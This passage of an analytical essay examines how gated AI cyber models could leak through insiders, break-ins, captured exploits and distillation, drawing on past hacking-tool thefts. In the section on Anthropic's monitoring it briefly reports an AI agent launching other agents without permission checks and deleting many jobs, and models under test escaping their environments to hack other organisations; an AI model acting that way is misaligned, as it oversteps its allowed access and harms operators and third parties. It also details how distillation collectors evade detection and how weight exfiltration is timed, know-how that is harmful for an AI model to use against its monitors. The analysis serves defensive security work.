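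An insider could also take what the model produces, without needing access to its weights. Employees who can use a gated model without its filters could ask it for exploits and sell them to a broker such as Operation Zero, which in 2023 offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. This comes closest to what Williams did. The exploits would be small files, and the employee could make new ones instead of stealing them from colleagues, as Williams apparently did in most cases.

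Lists of unfixed flaws are just as easy to carry, and staff who help get the flaws fixed need to see some of the details. A copied list would lose value as people fixed the flaws, much as the Coruna exploits did, but it could contain many more ways to break in than Williams sold.

An employee might also change who can use the model, without taking anything. An account administrator could approve a fake customer or switch off the filters for an accomplice, much as Schulte restored his own access rights at the CIA. The company could reverse this as soon as it found out.

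An insider who leaked the weights would give the recipient everything the model can do. No employee of a leading AI developer is publicly known to have done this. Outsiders who had received the files leaked Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's "miqu". The number of employees who can read the weights of Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber is not public. Researchers need to work with a model's internals and engineers need to keep it running, but most of them don't need a complete file they can copy.

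### Whether size and logging change the odds

People who expect the old pattern to repeat can point to insiders' motives. AI companies employ people who get into debt, quarrel with colleagues, resent their managers or want to start their own businesses. High pay did not stop Williams, who made more than $775,000 in the year he became general manager. Some employees may also believe that a powerful model should not belong to one company, which would give them a reason other than money to publish it.

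A leading model may be harder for an insider to steal than an exploit, because its weights probably take up a terabyte or more, while an exploit takes up very little. But insiders have moved large amounts of data before. Martin took home about 50 terabytes, and Schulte may have taken up to 34. Still, the CIA's task force thought size had helped to protect one folder.

Where the data is kept matters more. Williams worked at a terminal on the network that held Trenchant's code, and could attach a drive to it. An AI company's weights are normally on machines in distant data centres, which most staff reach through a laptop. To take a complete copy, they would have to send it across a network, where the company can limit how fast data leaves. The small group who maintain the machines may have other ways to reach the file, as may staff at cloud partners that run the models.

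In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way and that it required a second person to approve any access to its weights. If the CIA had applied the second rule to its archives, Schulte would have needed an accomplice or a careless colleague. But Anthropic also changed its policy that month so that its new security standard did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request additional access. Williams and Schulte were insiders of this kind, so although the controls were still worth having, Anthropic was not promising that they would stop someone like them.

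OpenAI has also tried to reduce the number of people who know each secret. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had started to restrict projects to staff with specific approval, moved some of its technology to computers without an internet connection and blocked outside connections by default. These measures address the failures the CIA found, particularly the lack of compartments. But researchers who can't see each other's work may repeat it or miss an error.

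Giving fewer people access to the weights greatly reduces the risk of theft if the risk per person stays the same. If each person with access had a one in ten thousand chance of taking the weights in a given year, cutting their number from 2,000 to 50 would lower the yearly risk of a theft from about 18% to 0.5%. Nobody knows the true rate per person, but it is probably higher among the 50 than among the rest, because they can take the weights more easily and a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on recruiting them.

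Logging helps most against employees who are not in charge of it. A company that records every request to an internal model could notice an engineer asking for phone exploits unrelated to his job. Trenchant could not have had that warning, because its staff were supposed to handle exploits. An AI company's cyber team is in the same position as Trenchant's staff. Its work involves the same requests, and its members could take a few of the results with them unnoticed, as someone at a customer with Red Team Access might.

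The maker would also have fewer chances to discover a theft of weights. Williams had to keep dealing with his buyer because exploits need upkeep, and the FBI learned of the stolen code when a broker was selling it. Stolen weights keep working without any help from the thief. A state that bought them would have good reason to run them privately and no need to resell them.

On balance, an employee is less likely to take a gated model than an exploit, provided that the company actually keeps the weights where nobody can copy them alone. Training recipes, lists of flaws, and exploits the model has written are easier to take, because they are small and more people need them for their work. For these, the history of hacking tools is a fair guide to what AI companies should expect.

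Whether insiders take a model out also depends heavily on who checks the most senior people. Trenchant put the man who could see all the logs in charge of finding the leak. An AI company can avoid that by sending its records to a team that administrators and executives can't overrule, keeping them from editing those records, and letting an outsider investigate when the leak may have come from senior staff.

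## Whether outsiders can break in and copy it

An outsider may break into a maker's network and copy its tool. Hackers did this to the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015 and to the American security company FireEye in 2020. Someone also got hold of a collection of NSA exploits by 2016, and nobody has proved how. An intruder at an AI company would look for the model's weights, which are far larger than a typical hacking tool and so harder to move off a network unnoticed.

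### One hacker at Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold police forces and intelligence services a program called Remote Control System. According to EDRi's *Surveillance technology company Hacking Team hacked* (2015), a customer could install it on a computer or phone without the user's knowledge. It could then read encrypted files and emails, record Skype calls, and turn on the microphone and camera.

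On July 5, 2015, a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher took over Hacking Team's Twitter account and posted a link to more than 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including emails, invoices, passwords and customer lists. About 80% of the source code for its spyware ended up online, according to *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre.

The customer lists show why a stranger with political aims would choose Hacking Team. They included security and police services in Sudan, Ethiopia, Russia, Bahrain and Uzbekistan, as well as the FBI and several European forces, according to OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm 'Hacking Team' Gets Hacked*. The Independent reported that one spreadsheet marked Sudan's intelligence service as "not officially supported". Phineas Fisher had broken into Gamma International, another maker of government spyware,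 the year before.

The hacker who broke into Hacking Team later published a guide to the break-in and estimated that it had taken about 100 hours of work. The hacker got in through a previously unreported flaw in a device that connected the company's network to the internet, then found poorly protected backups, recovered an administrator's password from them and gained control of most of the network. Hacking Team kept its source code on a separate network, but some administrators could reach both, and the hacker crossed over through one of their computers.

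Hacking Team told its customers to stop using the software immediately, according to Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015). Its spokesman also warned the public that terrorists, extortionists and others with the technical ability could "deploy this technology at will", as quoted in Dissent's *Hacking Team claims terrorists can now use its tools* (2015).

He was right that others would use it, although the best-documented users were spies. In 2017 the Finnish security company F-Secure reported that a group it called Callisto had attacked military personnel, officials and journalists in Europe with spyware from the leaked files. The group seems to have used ready-made installers rather than building from the source code. Britain later linked Callisto to Russia's security service, the FSB. In 2020 Kaspersky described spyware that survived even when the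 victim replaced the hard drive, because it hid in the chip that starts the computer. Its developers, who probably spoke Chinese, had built the part stored on that chip largely from Hacking Team's code. Hacking Team could not recall the code, just as Cobalt Strike's owner could not recall cracked copies, and other groups were still building on it five years after the theft.

### FireEye, a strong defender

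The theft at FireEye is harder to dismiss than the one at Hacking Team, which had weak passwords and unprotected backups, because other companies hired FireEye to investigate their own break-ins. On December 8, 2020, FireEye announced that hackers working for a state had stolen the tools its red team used to test clients' defences. These ranged from simple scripts to frameworks that resembled Cobalt Strike. None contained a zero-day, and FireEye published more than 300 detection rules and other countermeasures so that defenders could recognise the tools.

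The hackers got into FireEye through an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. They had tampered with the update, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. FireEye discovered them after they registered a new device on an employee's account and the security staff asked him about it. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

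FireEye said it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the stolen tools. The SVR had its own tools and little reason to publish FireEye's. Phineas Fisher, by contrast, wanted to make Hacking Team's files public. The likely harm from a theft therefore depends on who commits it as well as on what they take.

### How the NSA's exploits got out

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a set of exploits for firewalls and offered to auction more. It attracted few bids. In April 2017 it released exploits for Windows, which the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks later used. Security researchers had already linked the files to the Equation Group, their name for a hacking team that most of them believe belongs to the NSA. The Intercept added evidence when it found that an identifying code in the files matched one in a secret NSA manual leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden.

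Nobody has faced charges for passing the files to the Shadow Brokers, and the NSA has never said publicly how it lost them. There are several competing explanations.

One explanation is carelessness. In September 2016 Reuters reported that investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operator had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them there. The dates fit, because the newest files in the first release came from 2013. But the 2017 releases included presentation slides and internal notes, which an operator would have had no reason to take on a hacking operation.

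Those documents made some researchers suspect an insider. One suspect was Harold Martin, the contractor who hoarded files, partly because someone using his Twitter account had sent cryptic messages to Kaspersky researchers shortly before the first release, according to a 2019 Politico report. But the FBI arrested him in August 2016, and the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in jail. A thief could also have copied the files from his home without his knowledge. They could have been stolen from Nghia Pho's home computer too, though no public evidence shows that it held these particular files.

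The Shadow Brokers may have broken into the NSA's network themselves, but that explanation of the leak has the weakest evidence. The best-known leak of hacking tools may therefore not be a case of outsiders breaking into the maker. People who cite it to predict that hackers will steal weights from an AI company are assuming that outsiders broke in, but investigators never published how the tools got out.

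The theories also don't apply equally well to AI. An operator has to send an exploit to machines near the target and can forget it there, but a model runs in its own data centre, so its weights don't need to go near a target. Employees could still take weights home, as Martin and Pho did with classified files, though several terabytes would be more awkward to take.

### RAND's list of 38 routes

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to turn this history into a forecast about weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to a compromised supplier, an armed break-in and a military takeover. They generally included a method only if they found it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented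 on it thought it likely, or if several said it had happened in secret. They also cited the NSA and CIA breaches as proof that heavy spending on security does not prevent severe losses.

The researchers then sorted attackers into five groups by the size of the operation they could mount, and defined a security level meant to stop each group.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
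|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

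Phineas Fisher, who worked alone for about 100 hours, belongs near level 2 on this scale. The hackers who reached FireEye through another company's software belong at level 4 or 5. An AI company at level 3 should therefore have been able to stop Fisher, but it could not have counted on stopping the FireEye hackers.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company. They judged eight routes feasible for states but not for the three weaker groups. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders, but disagreed widely about what states can do. RAND warned that its scores might be too low, partly because the public never hears about many state operations.

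RAND noted that a developer can help protect a model by putting it behind an interface that returns only answers, since most users, including most of the developer's staff, never need to read the whole file. But RAND also noted that customers expect the model to be online at all hours. The CIA and Trenchant could keep their tools on networks with no internet connection, but a company that serves customers online cannot isolate its model so completely.

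The scale also assumes that small groups have limited abilities, which is less true in 2026 than it was in 2024. RAND listed large-scale access to zero-days as a separate route and thought only the most capable attackers could use it. A criminal group with a strong cyber model might now find several zero-days by itself, and could use them to steal a competing gated model.

### What the companies say they can stop

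Anthropic has been more precise than most about which thieves it expects to stop. In its February 2026 risk report, it said it had built its protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded states that target the company with new chains of zero-days, about ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders, whom it had also excluded in 2025. Its commitment therefore covers a hacktivist like Phineas Fisher but not a state agency like Russia's SVR.

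Anthropic repeated this in August, in a second risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the company does not believe any leading developer can yet keep out the most capable state attackers. The company listed ten controls on access to its weights, but it blacked out caveats on six of them in the public version.

Anthropic also expects the problem to grow, because it keeps adding data centres run by different providers, some with less mature security than others, and because its models improve faster than its defences. Theft also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic does more to stop people from misusing accounts or distilling its models. If that last point is right, a well-run gate protects access partly by diverting the most determined attackers to stealing the weights.

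Outside assessments roughly agree. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at about RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended only about level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and reserved higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's own policy recommends level 4 to the industry. Zvi's later review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that Anthropic was still protecting its models as before and still excluding state attackers. By August, Anthropic also had an unreleased model, used only inside the company, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so a thief who got into the right system could take that model instead of the gated one.

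The risk of theft also depends on how many places hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic ships protected weights to many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff might be able to steal them. An Anthropic employee replied that the company does count partners' staff with physical access to the machines among the people it protects against. Since Fable and Mythos share weights, any of those sites that serves the public model also holds the gated one. According to the February report, Amazon also ran a government version of Claude on its classified clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor use. That version was a weaker model, and an outsider would find it hard to reach.

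Anthropic has tightened its defences since Mythos. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, the company said it had concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to interest well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody had allowed it.

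Anthropic's ability to notice an intruder is less reassuring. The August risk report describes how an employee working outside the company's automated monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents only because of the damage, so it might not notice a thief who was careful to cause none. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm that.

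That report also appears to give the outcome of Anthropic's investigation into the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April. After an outside tip, Anthropic found that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. Press reports had instead described a guessed web address, but the dates and the contractors match. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or reached its core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The platform could send requests to the model but apparently held no copy of it, so breaking into the platform did not bring anyone closer to the weights.

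### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Model weights are large, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the place where they are stored. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in May 2025, and expected to lower them until a thief who had compromised much of its network would still struggle to get a whole model out before the company noticed. Its February 2026 report gives the size of its weights only as "multi-terabyte".

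A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes now have, would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the network allowed out only one gigabyte a day, copying would take 1,000 days. An attacker could shorten either time by compressing the model first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size to a quarter, and the model usually loses only a little of its ability.

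| Outgoing data | Full file, 1 terabyte | Compressed file, 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 250 days |

The stricter cap would make much of the theft pointless. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, so a thief who needed 250 days would probably finish after a rival had published an equally good model. At 100 gigabytes a day, the company would have less than two weeks to notice the theft. Under the stricter cap, the Hacking Team files, about 400 gigabytes in all, would have taken more than a year to steal.

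The limit is hard to set so low, because a model that serves customers must send out its answers. A token, the piece of a word that a model handles at a time, takes about four bytes as text, so one gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens. A popular model produces far more than that every day. The company has to send the answers over their own path, check that the path carries nothing else, and apply the strict cap to all other outgoing traffic. It also has to cap the total across all machines, because if it only limited each machine to a gigabyte a day, an attacker who controlled 100 machines could remove the full terabyte in ten days.

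A cap on network traffic does not stop a thief who carries out a drive or copies the file somewhere with a looser limit. Anthropic addresses the second problem by restricting the storage locations where anyone can write weights. In its full May 2025 report, Anthropic suggested that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and called the traffic limits a step in that direction.

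The knowledge needed to build a model takes up too little space for its size to protect it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain techniques and design know-how, and a person can pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and reportedly took details of its technology from staff discussions, without reaching the systems where the company builds its models. That theft resembles those in the hacking-tool record more than a theft of weights would, because the useful material was small and many employees needed access to it.

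### What a thief needs to run it

According to RAND, someone with stolen weights also needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. Many engineers know the architecture, and a capable thief might work it out from the structure of the file.

A one-terabyte model needs at least six AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, and more memory to run. A single server with eight such chips would be enough, and costs several hundred thousand dollars. A model of several terabytes needs several servers with fast connections between them. A criminal without these machines could rent them, but would have to put a stolen, recognisable file in someone else's data centre.

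Running the model costs much less than training it. RAND estimated that models of the GPT-4 generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. At that rate, 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, cost less than $50. A model like Mythos costs considerably more to run, but someone who sells break-ins or ransomware could afford a much higher bill.

These costs favour a thief who rents out access, as sellers already do with Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel. One set of servers could handle many customers, whereas each user of a published file would have to find their own hardware. The seller would also want to keep the file private, since a buyer with a copy could open a competing service. So the most likely criminal market in a stolen model is a hosted service like Anthropic's, without the identity checks or filters. Police could at least go after the servers and payments,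 as Microsoft did with the website that Storm-2139 relied on.

Spies would be more discreet, since an intelligence service that stole Mythos to find zero-days would gain little by sharing it. But the Coruna iPhone kit went from targeted spying to criminal use within a year, so a state might not keep stolen weights to itself indefinitely.

### Leaving it in the open

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a restricted model without breaking in. In March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, Fortune learned of the model from a database that the company had mistakenly left public, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled a month later. The exposed documents described it as Anthropic's most capable model yet and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks, according to Curry (2026) in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*. Rivals and intelligence services thus learned,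 days before the launch, that Anthropic had a model worth stealing.

The database held drafts, which a company stores separately from model weights and under different rules, and nobody reported that the weights had been exposed. Critics went too far when they used the mistake as evidence that Anthropic could not protect the model itself. But such mistakes are common, and RAND's list includes both misconfigured systems and extra, less protected copies of sensitive data. A weights file is safe from this sort of error only if nobody puts a copy where the usual limits do not apply, for example during a rushed launch or a move to a new data centre.

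AI models also add a route that hacking tools never had. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had acted outside their test environments and hacked other organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

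## Whether using the capability gives it away

Outsiders can also get a restricted tool without access to its maker, because using an exploit means sending it to the target. The target's network may record the traffic, and the target's machine may keep the file, so each attack gives someone a chance to study the exploit and use it against others.

Attackers try to leave little evidence of their tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Coruna iPhone kit stopped if the visitor was browsing privately or the phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk. The kit also encrypted its later stages. But it sent its opening exploit unencrypted, and Google's researchers recovered that exploit in February 2025 while a surveillance company's customer was using it. Intelligence services can also recover exploits that other services use.

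### NSA tools in Chinese hands

In *Buckeye* (2019), the security company Symantec described what looked like a case of a hacking tool being given away by its use. It reported that Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group also known as APT3, had attacked targets in Hong Kong and Belgium on March 31, 2016, with a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA back door. The Shadow Brokers did not start publishing NSA files until that August, and released DoublePulsar the following April, so Buckeye can't have taken it from their publications.

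Symantec had no record of how Buckeye acquired DoublePulsar, so it looked for clues in the tool's features. Buckeye's variant included code for newer versions of Windows than the published one supported, and an extra layer of disguise that DoublePulsar's original developers may have written. Buckeye also never used the NSA's control program for launching such tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the NSA's toolkit. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic, possibly after observing an NSA attack. It considered a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider less likely as the source.

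The press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, was more confident, calling this the first case Symantec had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and attacking others with them. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, said nobody knew how Buckeye got the tool. Traffic capture is the best explanation for what Symantec found, but it is an inference.

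If Buckeye did capture the tool, it had to do a lot of work to use it. The group built its own program to deliver DoublePulsar. That program relied on two Windows flaws, one that the NSA's exploits also used and a zero-day that Buckeye supplied and Microsoft did not fix until March 2019. A recording would therefore have been much more useful to a group already good at finding flaws than to an ordinary criminal.

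*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) gives stronger evidence of copying. Itkin and Cohen, of the security company Check Point, were studying an exploit that gives an intruder already on a Windows computer full control of it. Microsoft had attributed the exploit to APT31, another Chinese group. Itkin and Cohen searched for other files containing an unusual table from its code and found NSA files from the Shadow Brokers' release.

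The two exploits used the same arbitrary numbers and the same two-character string, which speakers of Chinese, Korean and Japanese all found meaningless. These details had no effect on whether the exploits worked, so two programmers working separately are unlikely to have chosen the same ones. Itkin and Cohen used dates and mistakes to establish who had copied whom. The NSA files dated from 2013, and the earliest part of Jian, their name for the Chinese version, dated from October 2014. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense only in the NSA's version, because the NSA had used the same supporting code for a second exploit that did work on Windows 2000.

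Itkin and Cohen also concluded that APT31 had the NSA's actual files, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and had not rebuilt the exploit from network traffic. They could not say how the group got the files. It might have captured them during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, found them on a third party's network that both had entered, or taken them by attacking the NSA's own infrastructure. Using the exploit would have given it away in the first two cases, but the third would be an ordinary theft.

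APT31 then lost the exploit the same way. Staff at the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. An intelligence service that captures an exploit has good reason to keep quiet and use it, but a defender usually reports it, and the exploit then stops working against anyone who installs the patch.

### Russian attacks with spyware vendors' exploits

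The link between use and leakage is weaker in a later case. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks between November 2023 and July 2024 in which hackers planted exploits on Mongolian government websites to infect visitors' phones. Google, where Lecigne works, linked the attacks to Russia's APT29 with moderate confidence, partly because they used a program for stealing login data that Google had seen in a suspected APT29 campaign in 2021.

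The iPhone exploit triggered the flaw with exactly the same code as one that Intellexa, a spyware vendor, had used in September 2023, and it came with the same supporting tools. Lecigne took this as a strong sign that the two had the same author or supplier. The exploit for Google's Chrome browser was a looser match for one that NSO Group had been using in May 2024. Both used the same flaw and had very similar triggers, but they differed in design and worked on different ranges of Chrome versions. Lecigne thought the attackers had adapted NSO's exploit.

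Google does not know how the attackers got either exploit. They could have captured the exploits from a vendor's target, bought them from a dealer who also supplied the vendor, or stolen them. The case shows that a government can be using a vendor's method about two months after the vendor used it, but not that a secret zero-day leaked, because the flaws already had patches when the attackers used them.

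### Exploits and reports written by a gated model

Once somebody uses an exploit that Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber wrote, it is exposed in all the same ways as one a person wrote. A network can record it, and a security product can upload it for analysis, as happened to criminals' copies of Brute Ratel.

Approved customers differ from the NSA in whom they attack. A testing firm with Red Team Access uses its exploits against clients who have agreed to the test and have no reason to save an exploit to use on others. The danger is a hostile intruder already watching from inside the client's network, which was Itkin and Cohen's second possibility for Jian. Testers can reduce this risk by trying an exploit in a laboratory copy of the client's system first and using only known flaws on the live network. A tester who finds a zero-day can prove it in the laboratory and report it without ever sending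 it over the client's network.

Vulnerability reports are harder to keep private because the people who maintain each program need the details to repair it. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic vets none of them. Once they publish a repair, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. The partners in Anthropic's first programme found a great many flaws. Because gated models can find more flaws, using them for defence has the drawback of sending more of these reports to more people.

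The target learns very little about the model. If an agent attacks a network, the defenders may record which commands it ran and in what order. They don't get the model's weights, and they can't ask it for another exploit. Buckeye similarly seems to have obtained a few of the NSA's tools but not its ability to make more. A model's customers can learn more from it than its targets can, because they choose the questions and see all the answers.

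### How distillation works

Distillation turns those answers into training material. Researchers call the model that supplies them the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. AI companies do this with their own models all the time, to make smaller and cheaper versions. A company that wants to copy a rival's model through its public service goes through these steps:

1. It prepares a large, varied set of tasks that call for the skill it wants, such as programs that contain flaws.
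2. It sends each task to the teacher and saves the complete answer, preferably with the reasoning that led to it.
3. It discards the bad answers. It can run code to see whether it works, and ask a strong model to grade the rest.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer one token at a time.

In the last step, the student gives a probability *p* to the token the teacher produced, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty, −ln *p*. The penalty is 2.3 if the student gave that token a 10% chance and 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. Over millions of tokens, the student becomes more likely to continue a piece of work as the teacher would, including on new tasks that resemble those it was trained on.

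A company can also train the student on the teacher's scores instead of its answers. The student attempts the tasks, the teacher scores the attempts, and training reinforces the ones that scored well.

The reasoning is valuable because it shows how the teacher model reached its answer. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and withholds the original. Anthropic (2026) found that one company had sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different method of extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that a flaw in how OpenAI compresses long conversations let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

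### What Anthropic accused Chinese companies of

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

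Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which would not look odd for a busy programmer, but Anthropic says the pattern across accounts gave the campaigns away. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and were active at the same times. Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

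*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the accusation in Fortune the next day, without a reply from any of the three companies. It describes a sceptical reception, with commentators pointing out that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a fair complaint about Anthropic's standing to object, but it doesn't affect whether the counts are right.

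In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic said that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba's total for May to July was more than 151 million. The periods overlap, so either Alibaba's activity increased enormously after the letter or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

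| Company | Period | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
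| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Some of this traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and kept the exchanges as training data.

The Chinese response has mostly come from outside Alibaba. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors.

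Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has used the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The advisory's details need some care, though. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its sources, and those models weren't released until August and September 2025.

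The rough volume of collection is therefore fairly well supported. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure how much this collection contributed to their models, since they also train them in other ways.

### How much hacking skill carries over

Zhipu's campaign shows that a competitor considered hacking skill worth distilling. Its researchers built practice hacking challenges from public collections of known flaws and had another American company's top model solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Hacking suits distillation in one respect, because whoever collects the solutions can test whether each exploit works and keep only the successes. Anthropic did not report how much the campaign improved Zhipu's GLM 5.3, so the campaign shows what Zhipu attempted but not whether it worked.

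A collector may not need to ask about hacking. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a student model could gain dangerous cyber abilities from exchanges that contained little about hacking, because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. It also found that distillation brought significant gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. The September report gives no scores for either finding. If the first finding holds up, it matters a great deal for Anthropic's gate, because Fable's filters let ordinary programming and mathematics through, and Fable has the same weights as Mythos, which writes exploits for its customers.

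That material may already have reached a competitor. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. But Anthropic says only one distillation case in its report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not have or chose not to publish.

Distillation also removes refusals, because the student learns to imitate the teacher's saved answers and collectors keep the ones where the teacher helped. This has limited value for a hacking model, since anyone who holds a model's weights can train it not to refuse. A gated model could be more useful as a source of complete worked examples, in which it finds a hard flaw and tries several approaches before one works. A public model's filters would block most of these.

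Nobody has published a test comparing how much a student model improves when trained on a gated model's examples with how much it improves when trained on a public model's answers. The student would probably do best on problems like those in the examples and worse on long, unfamiliar attacks, where it has to notice its own mistakes. Its size and earlier training would also limit it. On present evidence, distillation can pass on a useful part of a gated model's hacking skill, but whether the student can match the gated model is unknown.

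### Whether a small user base exposes bulk collection

A gated programme removes the collectors' main advantage, the ability to replace banned accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. A vetted customer who loses access would have to get a new organisation with a new professional history through the checks, and couldn't do that thousands of times. This probably helps explain why Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos by September.

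Whether monitoring would notice someone collecting a model's outputs depends on how much they collect. An organisation with Red Team Access can have 75 users. To match Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each user would have to make about 40,000, which any monitoring would catch. Matching Zhipu's rate would take about 2,700 each. But collecting as many exchanges as Xiaomi did, over the same period, would take only about 270 per user a day, and an agent working on one difficult test could plausibly make that many requests. Anthropic says that useful gains need fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered, so a patient collector could take less and stay within the range of normal work.

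The other warning signs are also weaker in such an account. Anthropic looks for large volumes of requests concentrated on a narrow skill and for content that would be valuable in training, and an exploit developer's ordinary work fits both descriptions. Anthropic might still detect a collector who kept sending the same template with a different program attached. If it doesn't keep a customer's requests, it would have to spot this as they came in.

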